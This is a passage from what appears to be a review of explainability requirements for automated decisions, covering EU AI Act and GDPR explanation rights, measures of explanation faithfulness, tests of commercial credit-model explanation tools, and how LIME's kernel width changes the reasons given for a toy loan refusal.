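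Article 13 requires a system's developer (the "provider") to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. If a software company sold the loan model to a bank, Article 13 would entitle the bank, but not the applicant, to information. The instructions must be correct and complete, but the article does not specify how closely an explanation of an individual output must match the model's calculation. The bank might therefore have to run its own tests on any explanation tool sold with the model.

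Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, so in this respect it is broader than the one in the GDPR.

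Article 86 does not explicitly require these explanations to be accurate. "Main elements" is also vague, and could mean the factors that counted most, or little more than the outcome and the evidence considered. Courts will probably infer some requirement of accuracy, because the CJEU derived its "actually applied" standard from a right to "meaningful" information, and Article 86 also uses the word "meaningful".

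*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) goes further and derives technical properties from the Act. It assigns mandatory or desirable properties, such as faithfulness and robustness, to each provision that explicitly or implicitly requires explanations, then scores explanation methods against them. It interprets Article 86 as requiring explanations of individual decisions after the fact, and as limiting how complex those explanations can be. Methods with strong faithfulness and robustness repeatedly rank near the top. These results depend on the researchers' judgement of how strongly the law requires each property, so they are better evidence of how experts understand the Act than of what a court would enforce.

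Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it will not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers that. Article 86 may be most useful to people such as job applicants and students, when a human makes the final decision with the help of an AI system.

### When the AI Act's provisions apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. It will apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate from August 2, 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

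The date for Article 86 is less certain. The new regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date is still August 2, 2026, so people may in principle have had the right it grants since then. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the part with the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

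The amended Article 111 also points to a later start. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers must still comply by August 2, 2030. On this reading, Article 86 will have little effect before December 2027, and some private companies could keep using older systems for years without owing anyone an explanation under it. The regulation does not address the point expressly.

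### Medicine, insurance and public services

In medicine, the doctor often needs the explanation most. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to judge whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to trust a diagnosis that the model based on something irrelevant.

United States law relies on this kind of review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. If the software's explanation were unfaithful, doctors would be reviewing something other than that basis.

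The AI Act treats medical AI differently from AI used in lending. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device falls under the rules for regulated products, not Annex III. From August 2028, Article 13 will entitle a hospital to information about such a system. Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, so it will not give a patient a right to an explanation of a diagnosis.

Before an insurer uses a high-risk system to set prices, it must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary. The same applies to public authorities and to organisations that assess creditworthiness. Because the assessment is done beforehand and covers the system's effects in general, it cannot replace an explanation to a customer about a particular premium. It might still reveal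 a problem with explanations early, if the insurer considers how customers will be able to contest its prices.

Public bodies can do particular harm when they cannot explain their own systems. Górski describes Dutch cases in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families receiving childcare benefits. Officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and had no further insight into them, so even an official who sincerely wanted to give a family the real reasons could not have done so.

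People can sometimes also use freedom-of-information laws against public bodies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that India's Right to Information Act includes decision-making processes in its definition of information. The paper predicts that vendors of proprietary models will respond by invoking an exemption in the same Act.

### Accuracy in standards and banking supervision

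Accuracy is more explicit in some voluntary guidance than in the European statutes. In a report for the standards institute NIST, Phillips and colleagues (2021) propose four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and its users should be able to understand them. The explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated the output, which they call "explanation accuracy". The system should also operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it is sufficiently confident. These principles treat accuracy and intelligibility as separate requirements.

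Bank supervisors have to consider how much explainability to demand if it makes models perform worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are open to letting banks use complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and there are adequate safeguards. Where models are used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest that supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of risk or set an output floor, a minimum capital requirement that applies even if the model calculates a lower one.

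These safeguards work because a supervisor mainly wants to prevent the bank from taking too much risk. An output floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if no one can explain the fault. But it doesn't help an applicant find out why the bank refused a loan, and the CJEU does not accept a model's complexity as a reason not to explain the refusal. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with a model that it cannot lawfully use to make fully automated decisions about customers.

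### Whether explanations can be both true and short

Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an explanation must describe the procedure accurately and be short enough for an ordinary person to understand. This is easy for the loan model, because one sentence can state exactly which applicants the lender refuses. No short sentence could do this for a model with hundreds of inputs and thousands of interactions between them.

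The organisation would have to leave something out. It could make a true statement about part of the model's behaviour, such as which change would have reversed the decision, or it could describe a simpler procedure that gives similar results and present it as the model's own. The Court's objection to describing every step implies that organisations may omit details, but nothing in the judgment suggests that they may substitute a different procedure. The person receiving the explanation cannot tell whether the organisation has omitted details or described a different procedure.

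Górski thinks that the law should focus more on whether an organisation can justify its decision than on how its model works internally. People expect judges to give a convincing account of the facts and the law, not to report what happened in their brains. Górski argues that a bank should likewise give applicants a clear argument that they can act on and that connects the decision to their circumstances and the relevant rules. Formulas and numerical weights are of little use to applicants, and explanations made for developers are not always faithful to the model anyway.

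Considerable evidence supports the view that European law already requires intelligibility more than faithfulness. The CJEU repeatedly called for explanations that are "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". The statutes use similar words, and none of the provisions discussed above expressly requires an explanation to be accurate. Official guidelines on the GDPR, which Górski quotes, recommend telling people what categories of data an organisation uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile, and how it uses that profile in the decision. A company could do all this without stating which factors mattered most in an individual case. National courts have also generally held that people need not receive enough information to recalculate their scores.

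But the comparison with judges has a weakness. A higher court can overturn a ruling if the judge's stated reasons are not sufficient to support it. A private lender is free to refuse credit for many reasons, so it could usually find one that sounds adequate, whatever the model had done. If the law required only a good justification, a lender could hide discrimination behind a harmless reason, the abuse that the American notices are meant to deter.

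The words "actually applied" are meant to rule this out, and the Court included them in its formal answer as well as its reasoning. The GDPR therefore seems to require explanations to be faithful as well as intelligible, but intelligibility is probably much easier to enforce. Anyone can judge whether an explanation is clear by reading it, but an authority judging whether it is faithful needs access to the model and a way to measure how well the explanation matches it, which neither the GDPR nor the AI Act provides.

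## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness. Most involve changing the input, running the model again, and comparing the new output with what the explanation implies. An auditor can do this without knowing how the model works inside. But different measures can rank the same two explanations differently, even for a model as simple as the loan model.

### Deleting the stated reasons

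DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for models that classify text, where the explanation is a set of words from the text. If s(x) is the model's score for an input x, and R is the set of features that the explanation names, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much deleting the named features lowers the score. A large drop means the output depended on them. Sufficiency measures how much deleting everything else lowers the score. Here a small drop is better, because it means the named features are almost enough to support the output by themselves.

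For the loan model, deleting a factor can mean changing it from 1 to 0. The table compares three notices that each name two of the applicant's four factors. The last column gives another measure, the average fall in the score from deleting each named factor separately.

| Factors named | Both cleared (comprehensiveness, higher is better) | Other two cleared (sufficiency, lower is better) | Each cleared alone, average (higher is better) |
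|---|---|---|---|
| History, utilisation | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Clearing delinquency and inquiries together lowers the score by 5.5, while clearing history and utilisation together lowers it by only 4, so of the first two notices, the one naming delinquency and inquiries looks more faithful. Clearing the factors one at a time reverses the order, because clearing either history or utilisation removes their whole interaction.

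The notice that takes one factor from each pair has the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency of the three. A different notice therefore scores best in each column, even though the model is fully known and none of the notices contains an invented reason.

DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class as the score. The table uses log-odds because the effects are easier to follow, and probabilities would give the same order in every column. Using the decision itself as the score would change the results more. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could not distinguish the three notices, because clearing both named factors leads to approval for all three, and so does clearing the other two factors. Only the last column would distinguish them, because clearing history or utilisation alone reverses the refusal, but clearing delinquency or inquiries alone does not.

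DeYoung and colleagues tested their measures on seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. For film reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that set how heavily it draws on each word. Attention agreed better with the human markings (0.42 against 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but deleting the words that LIME selected lowered the model's confidence more (0.19 against 0.13). By this measure, the more plausible explanation was less faithful. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

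### Changing features at random

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a software package for comparing explanation methods, uses random changes instead of deletions. Its "prediction gap on important features" (PGI) is the average change in the model's prediction, |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is a copy of the input with random changes to the features that the explanation ranks highest. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low "prediction gap on unimportant features" (PGU), which is calculated the same way but with random changes to the remaining features.

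The result can depend on how large the random changes are. If each change to the loan application clears each named factor with probability p, independently of the other, the average change in log-odds is 5.5p for delinquency and inquiries and 4(2p − p²) for history and utilisation. At p = 0.5 these averages are 2.75 and 3, so the notice naming history and utilisation looks more faithful. At p = 0.8 they are 4.4 and 3.84, which favours the notice naming delinquency and inquiries. The order switches at p = 0.625, and an auditor cannot tell from the loan or the applicant which value of p to use.

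Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to HELOC, a popular dataset in research on credit models, which covers 9,871 people and has 23 features. For a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up one term per feature to get the log-odds, LIME had a PGI of 0.076, SHAP 0.045, and random rankings of the features 0.039. They also compared each method's top features with the features that had the largest coefficients in the model. The overlap was 91% for LIME, 20% for SHAP, and 15% for the random rankings.

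SHAP can still be useful for credit models despite this result. In a logistic regression, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value, so a feature with a large coefficient gets little weight if the applicant's value is close to the reference. PGI is calculated by adding noise to features whether or not the applicant's values are unusual, so it tends to be higher for methods that pick the largest coefficients. Those methods show which features the model is most sensitive to, while SHAP shows which features set this applicant's score apart. The CFPB's example methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, are much closer to SHAP, so a lender that followed them exactly could get a poor PGI.

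### Checking the numbers in an attribution

The measures above only use the set or ranking of features. An attribution also gives numbers, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test whether those numbers predict how the score will change:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the attribution, I is a change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over all the changes considered. The product φ·I is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, and it predicts how far the score will fall. The actual fall is s(x) − s(x − I). Infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better.

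One attribution for the loan applicant assigns 2 to history, 2 to utilisation, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. It splits the interaction between history and utilisation equally, as Shapley values do. A second attribution gives each factor the full effect of clearing it alone, which raises history and utilisation to 4 each and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Changes considered | Infidelity of (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Infidelity of (4, 4, 3, 2.5) |
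|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 2 | 0 |
| All four factors together | 0 | 16 |
| Every combination, equally likely | 2.1 | 4.3 |

When factors are cleared one at a time, the second attribution predicts every change exactly. The first predicts a fall of 2 each for history and utilisation, but the actual fall is 4 each, so its squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2. Clearing all four factors together lowers the score by 9.5, which matches the first attribution's total. The second attribution's total is 13.5 because it counts the interaction twice.

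Clearing everything at once is a weak test because it checks only the total. An attribution that assigned all 9.5 points to inquiries would also have an infidelity of 0.

Yeh and colleagues prove that such results are general. If the only change is from the actual case to one reference case, any attribution with the right total is optimal. If the changes remove one feature at a time, the optimal attribution is the separate effect of removing each feature. If they remove combinations of features, weighted in a particular way, Shapley values are optimal. They present this as a strength, because one formula covers many existing methods and can generate new ones. But it is a problem for someone choosing between explanations, because the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

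### The choices behind a measure

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to think about these disagreements. They rewrite eight measures, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency, PGI, PGU and infidelity, in a common form that exposes three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered versions of the case to run through the model.
- **Assessment:** what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
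- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number, usually by averaging.

The one-at-a-time measure is not one of the eight, but it fits the same form. Like comprehensiveness, it counts a fall in the score in the explanation's favour, and the two differ only in their comparisons. Infidelity has a different assessment, in which a fall counts in the explanation's favour only if the attribution predicted it. Shanklin and colleagues also construct an artificial model with four features and three attributions. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rate a different attribution as the most faithful.

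Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of factors does not. "Credit history, card utilisation" could mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, that they were enough for a refusal, or that they contributed the most points. Each claim calls for a different test. The authors therefore reject both the view that at most one of these measures can be right and the view that they are all imprecise measurements of the same quantity. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim it makes, and only then can it be faithful or unfaithful.

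This argument is convincing for lists of factors, and the loan example supports it. No further fact about the model could settle which column of the first table is right. Shanklin and colleagues also suggest that researchers agree on the underlying concept, which is less clear. Their framework admits only measures that compare the model's scores for different inputs, so it partly builds in that agreement. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process. Two models could calculate identical scores in different ways, and no measure in the framework could distinguish an explanation of one from an explanation of the other. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could define faithfulness this way, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of features.

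Lenders could also exploit this flexibility by picking the measure that makes their software look best. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that lenders report and justify each of the three choices so that others can challenge them.

### What refusal notices require of a measure

Shanklin and colleagues investigate how far the law settles these choices by examining the Wells Fargo procedure of Nair and colleagues. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

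They conclude that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, for three reasons. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The CFPB's first example method uses applicants who barely passed. Applicants who want to qualify next time also need to know where they fell short of the actual standard. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

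They do not find an answer to how a joint effect should influence the order of reasons. Splitting the effect avoids counting the same points twice. But in the loan model example, splitting gives history and utilisation 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. That notice would not help an applicant whose utilisation figure was wrong, even though correcting that figure would lower the score more than correcting either listed factor.

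Ranking factors by their separate effects would solve this problem but create another. Suppose the model added 4 points if the applicant had either a short history or high utilisation, instead of requiring both. For an applicant with both, removing either one alone would not change the score, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat the example as an objection that supporters of Shapley values must answer, rather than propose a replacement rule. They also leave the assessment and aggregation choices for future work.

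Their two conclusions may be more closely connected than they suggest. The notice names delinquency and inquiries because the applicant is compared with someone who has none of the four factors. The approved applicants closest to the threshold all have a delinquency and many inquiries. If the reference is one of them who has neither a short history nor high utilisation, the Shapley values are 2 each for history and utilisation and 0 for the other two factors, so the notice names history and utilisation. In this example, following their advice on the reference removes their objection to splitting the joint effect. It would not always do so, because an applicant could differ from a barely approved one on several interacting factors and some independent ones.

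A notice may list only factors that the model scored, whichever measure the lender chooses. Measures that test the named factors only as a group can miss violations of this rule. Suppose a notice lists utilisation and income, although the loan model does not use income. Clearing utilisation and changing the income figure lowers the score by 4, so this notice has the same comprehensiveness as the one listing history and utilisation. An auditor would have to test each factor separately, and in combination with the others, to find that income never makes a difference.

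### A test of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, is the main test of commercial explanation tools on credit models. It used records from one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States, covering people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether, within 24 months, new cardholders would seriously fall behind on any card, have a card debt written off, or go bankrupt, as about 15% of them did.

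The researchers trained four models on about half of roughly 600,000 records. A logistic regression and a small neural network were relatively simple and used 44 features each. A larger neural network and XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, used all 652 available features. The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10%, the same threshold as in the loan example, and asked for the four main drivers of each refusal. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four versions of the free tools SHAP and LIME.

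They ran two tests of faithfulness, which they call fidelity:

- **Nearest neighbours:** find another real applicant who closely resembles the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse this neighbour too.
- **Perturbation:** change the four named features in a favourable direction and see how much the predicted probability of default falls. The researchers compared the result with changes to four random features and to four features closely correlated with the named ones.

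The table shows average results. "SHAP" here covers the four tools that named the features with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most.

| Model | Source of the four features | Neighbours approved | Change in default probability (percentage points) | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
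| Complex | Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Random choice | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did much better than LIME in both tests. The features from the LIME tools were barely more informative than random ones, and in the perturbation test they beat random features only 56% of the time. A lender using such a tool could send notices that sound reasonable but have little to do with the model's decisions. Two other tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, which can select features that counted in the applicant's favour. They did worse than the four in the table, so a seemingly minor setting can make a difference.

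On the logistic regression, SHAP did better in the test with neighbours, but LIME did better in the perturbation test, where changing the features it named lowered the default probability more. This is the kind of reversal that the loan model shows, in real credit data and with commercial software. The result is not strong evidence for LIME, because the averages cover only a few tools and the best SHAP and LIME tools performed about equally well in the perturbation test.

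For the complex models, improving the four features named by even the best tool would have reversed only 15% of refusals. Blattner and Spiess attribute this partly to the models using several hundred features, each with a small influence, and partly to applicants who were far above the threshold. They also kept the changes within the range of values in the data. The four features could still be the most important ones, but a notice that lists them leaves out much of what led to the refusal.

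The study is also limited because nobody knew the correct reasons. It can show that one tool did better than another or than chance, but not that any tool found the principal reasons. Beating a random choice from 652 features is also a weak test. The comparison with correlated features is stricter, and the four SHAP tools passed it on every model in the table. Finally, the companies did not translate their features into the phrases that applicants read, so the study did not test for errors at that stage.

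### Applicants who could not exist

Most of these tests create artificial inputs, some of which could never occur. Blattner and Spiess's data include features such as an applicant's average and maximum card utilisation over the past year. Lowering the maximum without changing the average may produce an applicant whose average is higher than their maximum. The model was trained on data from real people, so its score for this applicant may be close to arbitrary, and a large change in the score would be poor evidence about the original decision. The loan model avoids this problem only because all sixteen combinations of its factors are possible.

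Deleting features can also remove too little information. Yeh and colleagues point out that deleting scattered pixels from an image loses almost no information, because the surrounding pixels show nearly the same thing, so they delete whole squares instead. Credit data are redundant in a similar way. A complex model may use separate features for payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late, and changing one may have little effect while the others stay the same. Grouping related features before testing them, as Nair and colleagues' procedure does, helps with both problems.

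Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) further object, in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, that a measure that runs artificial inputs through the model may favour methods that share its assumptions, such as LIME and SHAP, which use similar inputs. Shanklin and colleagues cite Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025), who judged some measures too unreliable for practical use.

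Rawal and colleagues also criticise comparisons with a supposedly correct explanation, such as the coefficients of a linear model. Many of these comparisons use only the order of the features. An explanation that ranks the first feature above the second gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first in the other.

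Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. This resembles Blattner and Spiess's test with neighbours and fits the idea that a good explanation should help people anticipate what the model will do.

But when features are correlated, a test on real cases can miss that an explanation relies on the wrong ones. The rule that used race to reproduce the predictions of a model based on age and criminal record could do well on such a test, and so could a refusal notice that named a factor the model never scored. To expose the error, someone has to change one feature and hold its correlates fixed, which often means creating an unusual or impossible applicant.

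The two kinds of test therefore suit different questions. If changing a factor never alters the score for any applicant, real or artificial, the model ignores that factor and a notice must not list it. If the score changes only for impossible applicants, the factor played no part in any real applicant's refusal. Ranking the factors that did play a part requires realistic comparisons. When two factors almost always occur together, the data may contain too few of these comparisons to determine which mattered more.

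## Local surrogate models (LIME)

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a prediction by changing the input many times, running the model on each altered version, and fitting a simple surrogate model to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. They accepted that a short explanation can rarely be faithful to a complex model everywhere, so they required only that it match the model near the case being explained. Much of the later research is about what should count as near, because different definitions can produce different reasons for the same decision.

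### How LIME works

LIME has five steps:

1. Describe the case in yes/no components that a person can understand. In a text, each component is the presence of a word. In tabular data, such as loan applications, LIME by default cuts each numerical feature into four ranges, and a component equals 1 if a value falls in the same range as the applicant's.
2. Create samples by changing components at random.
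3. Run the model on each sample and record the output.
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted samples, using only a few components, and read its coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, if f is the model and x is the case, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the samples z, so L is the surrogate's total squared error, with more weight on samples close to x. The weight is

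π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)²/σ²)

where σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A sample at distance σ has 37% of the weight of the original case, and one at distance 2σ has less than 2%.

Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most K features and to infinity for all others, which limits surrogates to K features. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so they select features with Lasso, a type of regression that drops weak ones, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

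Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them labelled as atheism. A developer who sees a suspicious word like this can check it against the data. Refusal notices need more reliable explanations, because applicants cannot check the model and may act on whatever reasons they receive.

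### The loan model with equal weights

The loan model has only sixteen kinds of applicant, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. If they all have equal weight, as with a very wide kernel, the linear surrogate that best fits the score is

−9 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q

The coefficients of delinquency and inquiries are exactly right, but a linear surrogate has to replace the interaction 4HU with separate terms for history and utilisation. The best replacement, −1 + 2H + 2U, is 1 point too low for applicants who have both factors or neither, and 1 point too high for those who have just one.

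The surrogate is a poor guide to what would have changed the decision, even though it is a good fit by the usual measure. Its R² is 0.85, meaning that it accounts for 85% of the variation in the score.

| Factor cleared | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's decision | Model's score | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Refused | 1.5 | Refused |
| H (short history) | −1.5 | Refused | −2.5 | Approved |
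| U (high utilisation) | −1.5 | Refused | −2.5 | Approved |
| D (delinquency) | −2.5 | Approved | −1.5 | Refused |
| Q (inquiries) | −2.0 | Refused | −1.0 | Refused |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, which have the largest coefficients. An applicant who trusted the surrogate would wait for the delinquency to drop off the credit file, even though paying down the cards would have been enough.

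The surrogate gives the right decision for 13 of the 16 kinds of applicant. The three it gets wrong are among the four closest to this applicant, each of which differs from this applicant in a single factor.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a similar pattern with a neural network trained on artificial data. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points near the network's decision boundary. The surrogates' mean squared error was 0.1094 close to those points, but 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. An overall average can hide errors near the case being explained if most samples are further away. LIME's kernel is supposed to prevent this by giving distant samples less weight, but Burger's surrogates weighted all samples equally.

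### Narrowing the kernel

Suppose the squared distance between two applicants is the number of factors on which they differ. Each changed factor then multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−1/σ²). Samples that keep a given factor have a share p of the total weight, where

p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The surrogate's coefficients for history and utilisation become 4p each. A short history adds 4 points when utilisation is high and nothing when it is low. Samples with high utilisation have a share p of the weight, so the average effect is 4p. The coefficients for delinquency and inquiries stay at 3 and 2.5 because these factors have the same effect for everyone.

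| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of H and of U | Largest coefficients | Predicted score with H cleared | R² (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 2 | D, then Q | −1.5 (refused) | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 2.44 | D, then Q | −1.55 (refused) | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2.92 | D, then H and U tied | −1.71 (refused) | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 3.42 | H and U tied | −2.01 (refused) | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3.93 | H and U tied | −2.43 (approved) | 0.99 |

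When σ falls below about 0.95, history and utilisation overtake delinquency, and a notice with two reasons would list them instead of delinquency and inquiries, even though the lender's model and the applicant are unchanged. LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is 1.5 here. With this kernel, the default would therefore produce the notice that lists delinquency and inquiries and omits both decisive factors.

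At the two ends of this range, a very wide kernel gives (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and a very narrow one approaches (4, 4, 3, 2.5), which is the effect of clearing each factor alone. These are the two attributions compared in the previous section using infidelity.

The narrowest kernel gives the right answer about each single change in this example, but it would fail on the variant from the previous section in which either a short history or high utilisation is enough to add the 4 points. In that variant, it would give both features a coefficient close to zero.

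The results also depend on which output the surrogate fits. These calculations use the log-odds, while Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to a class. With probabilities and equal weights, the coefficients are 0.150 for both history and utilisation, 0.140 for delinquency and 0.116 for inquiries, so history and utilisation come first even without a narrow kernel. R² is only 0.49, because a straight line fits the probabilities much less well than the log-odds.

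### Evidence on kernel width and locality

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed mathematically that the kernel width can make an important feature disappear from LIME's explanation. They analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME on linear models, which should be the easiest case. One model had ten features but used only two, with the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, LIME gave these features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally to the model. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero.

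Their results also show that if a linear model ignores a feature, LIME's coefficient for it approaches zero as the number of samples grows. In the loan example, LIME would give income, which the model does not use, a coefficient of zero at every kernel width. So with enough samples, LIME may be fairly good at avoiding invented reasons in simple models, but much less reliable at ranking the real ones. The FinRegLab study suggests that LIME does worse on complex models, where the features it selected were barely more informative than random ones.

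LIME's sampling may be part of the reason. The software draws samples from the whole range of the data and relies on the kernel to make the explanation local. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that features that influence the model everywhere can then hide those that matter only near the case. They tested this on several datasets, including one on credit-card defaults, for which they trained a model of 200 decision trees. They measured how well each surrogate separated nearby points that the model put in different classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

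On the credit data, LIME averaged 0.67 with its default kernel width and 0.70 with a narrower width that the researchers had tuned for performance. Their own method averaged 0.85. It finds the closest point where the model's decision changes and samples around that point instead of around the applicant.

Narrowing the kernel also wastes samples. In an example from *GLIME* (2023), which proposes sampling closer to the case, LIME changes each of 20 components with a probability of one half, so only about 2 samples in 100,000 differ from the original in at most one component. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the others negligible weight, so the explanation depends on the few nearby samples. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that widening the kernel makes repeated explanations agree more with each other but fit the model less well near the case.

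Researchers have not agreed on a rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) lists the width among the most discussed parts of the method, in a literature of over 1,000 articles. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes LIME's definition of locality as a heuristic choice that is particularly hard to make when there are many features.

### Different answers from repeated runs

Because LIME draws its samples at random, two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to this randomness. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested this in *S-LIME* with a model that diagnosed breast cancer. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 samples each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

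Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, studied the problem on loan data from several Italian financial institutions. They proposed two measures:

- the average share of features that two runs have in common;
- how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs.

Ten runs of LIME on one borrower produced consistent explanations when the settings were suitable, but very different ones when the kernel width and regression penalty were poorly chosen.

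They had first cut the model down to 20 features because LIME performed badly on a version with 100, giving almost all of them similar, small coefficients. With so many features, the samples are all about equally far from the borrower, so the kernel weights them almost equally. Lenders whose models use several hundred features would have the same problem.

LIME was also less stable than SHAP in newer tests. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times per case on 50 cases from each of four datasets. They counted how many of the top places in the feature ranking were reliable across runs. For models made of many decision trees, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 0% to 36%.

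Reasons can also change because of small errors in the data, such as an inquiry count that is one entry out of date. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) proposes a score for these changes, with the heaviest penalties for changes in the most important features. This score is harder to interpret than a comparison of repeated runs, because a faithful explanation should change if one more inquiry really changes how the model treats an applicant.

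### Fidelity gaps between groups

A surrogate can also match the model better for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often LIME's surrogate gave the same decision as the model, and compared the results by sex or race. The table shows the average difference between groups, in percentage points, when the surrogate could use every feature.

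| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

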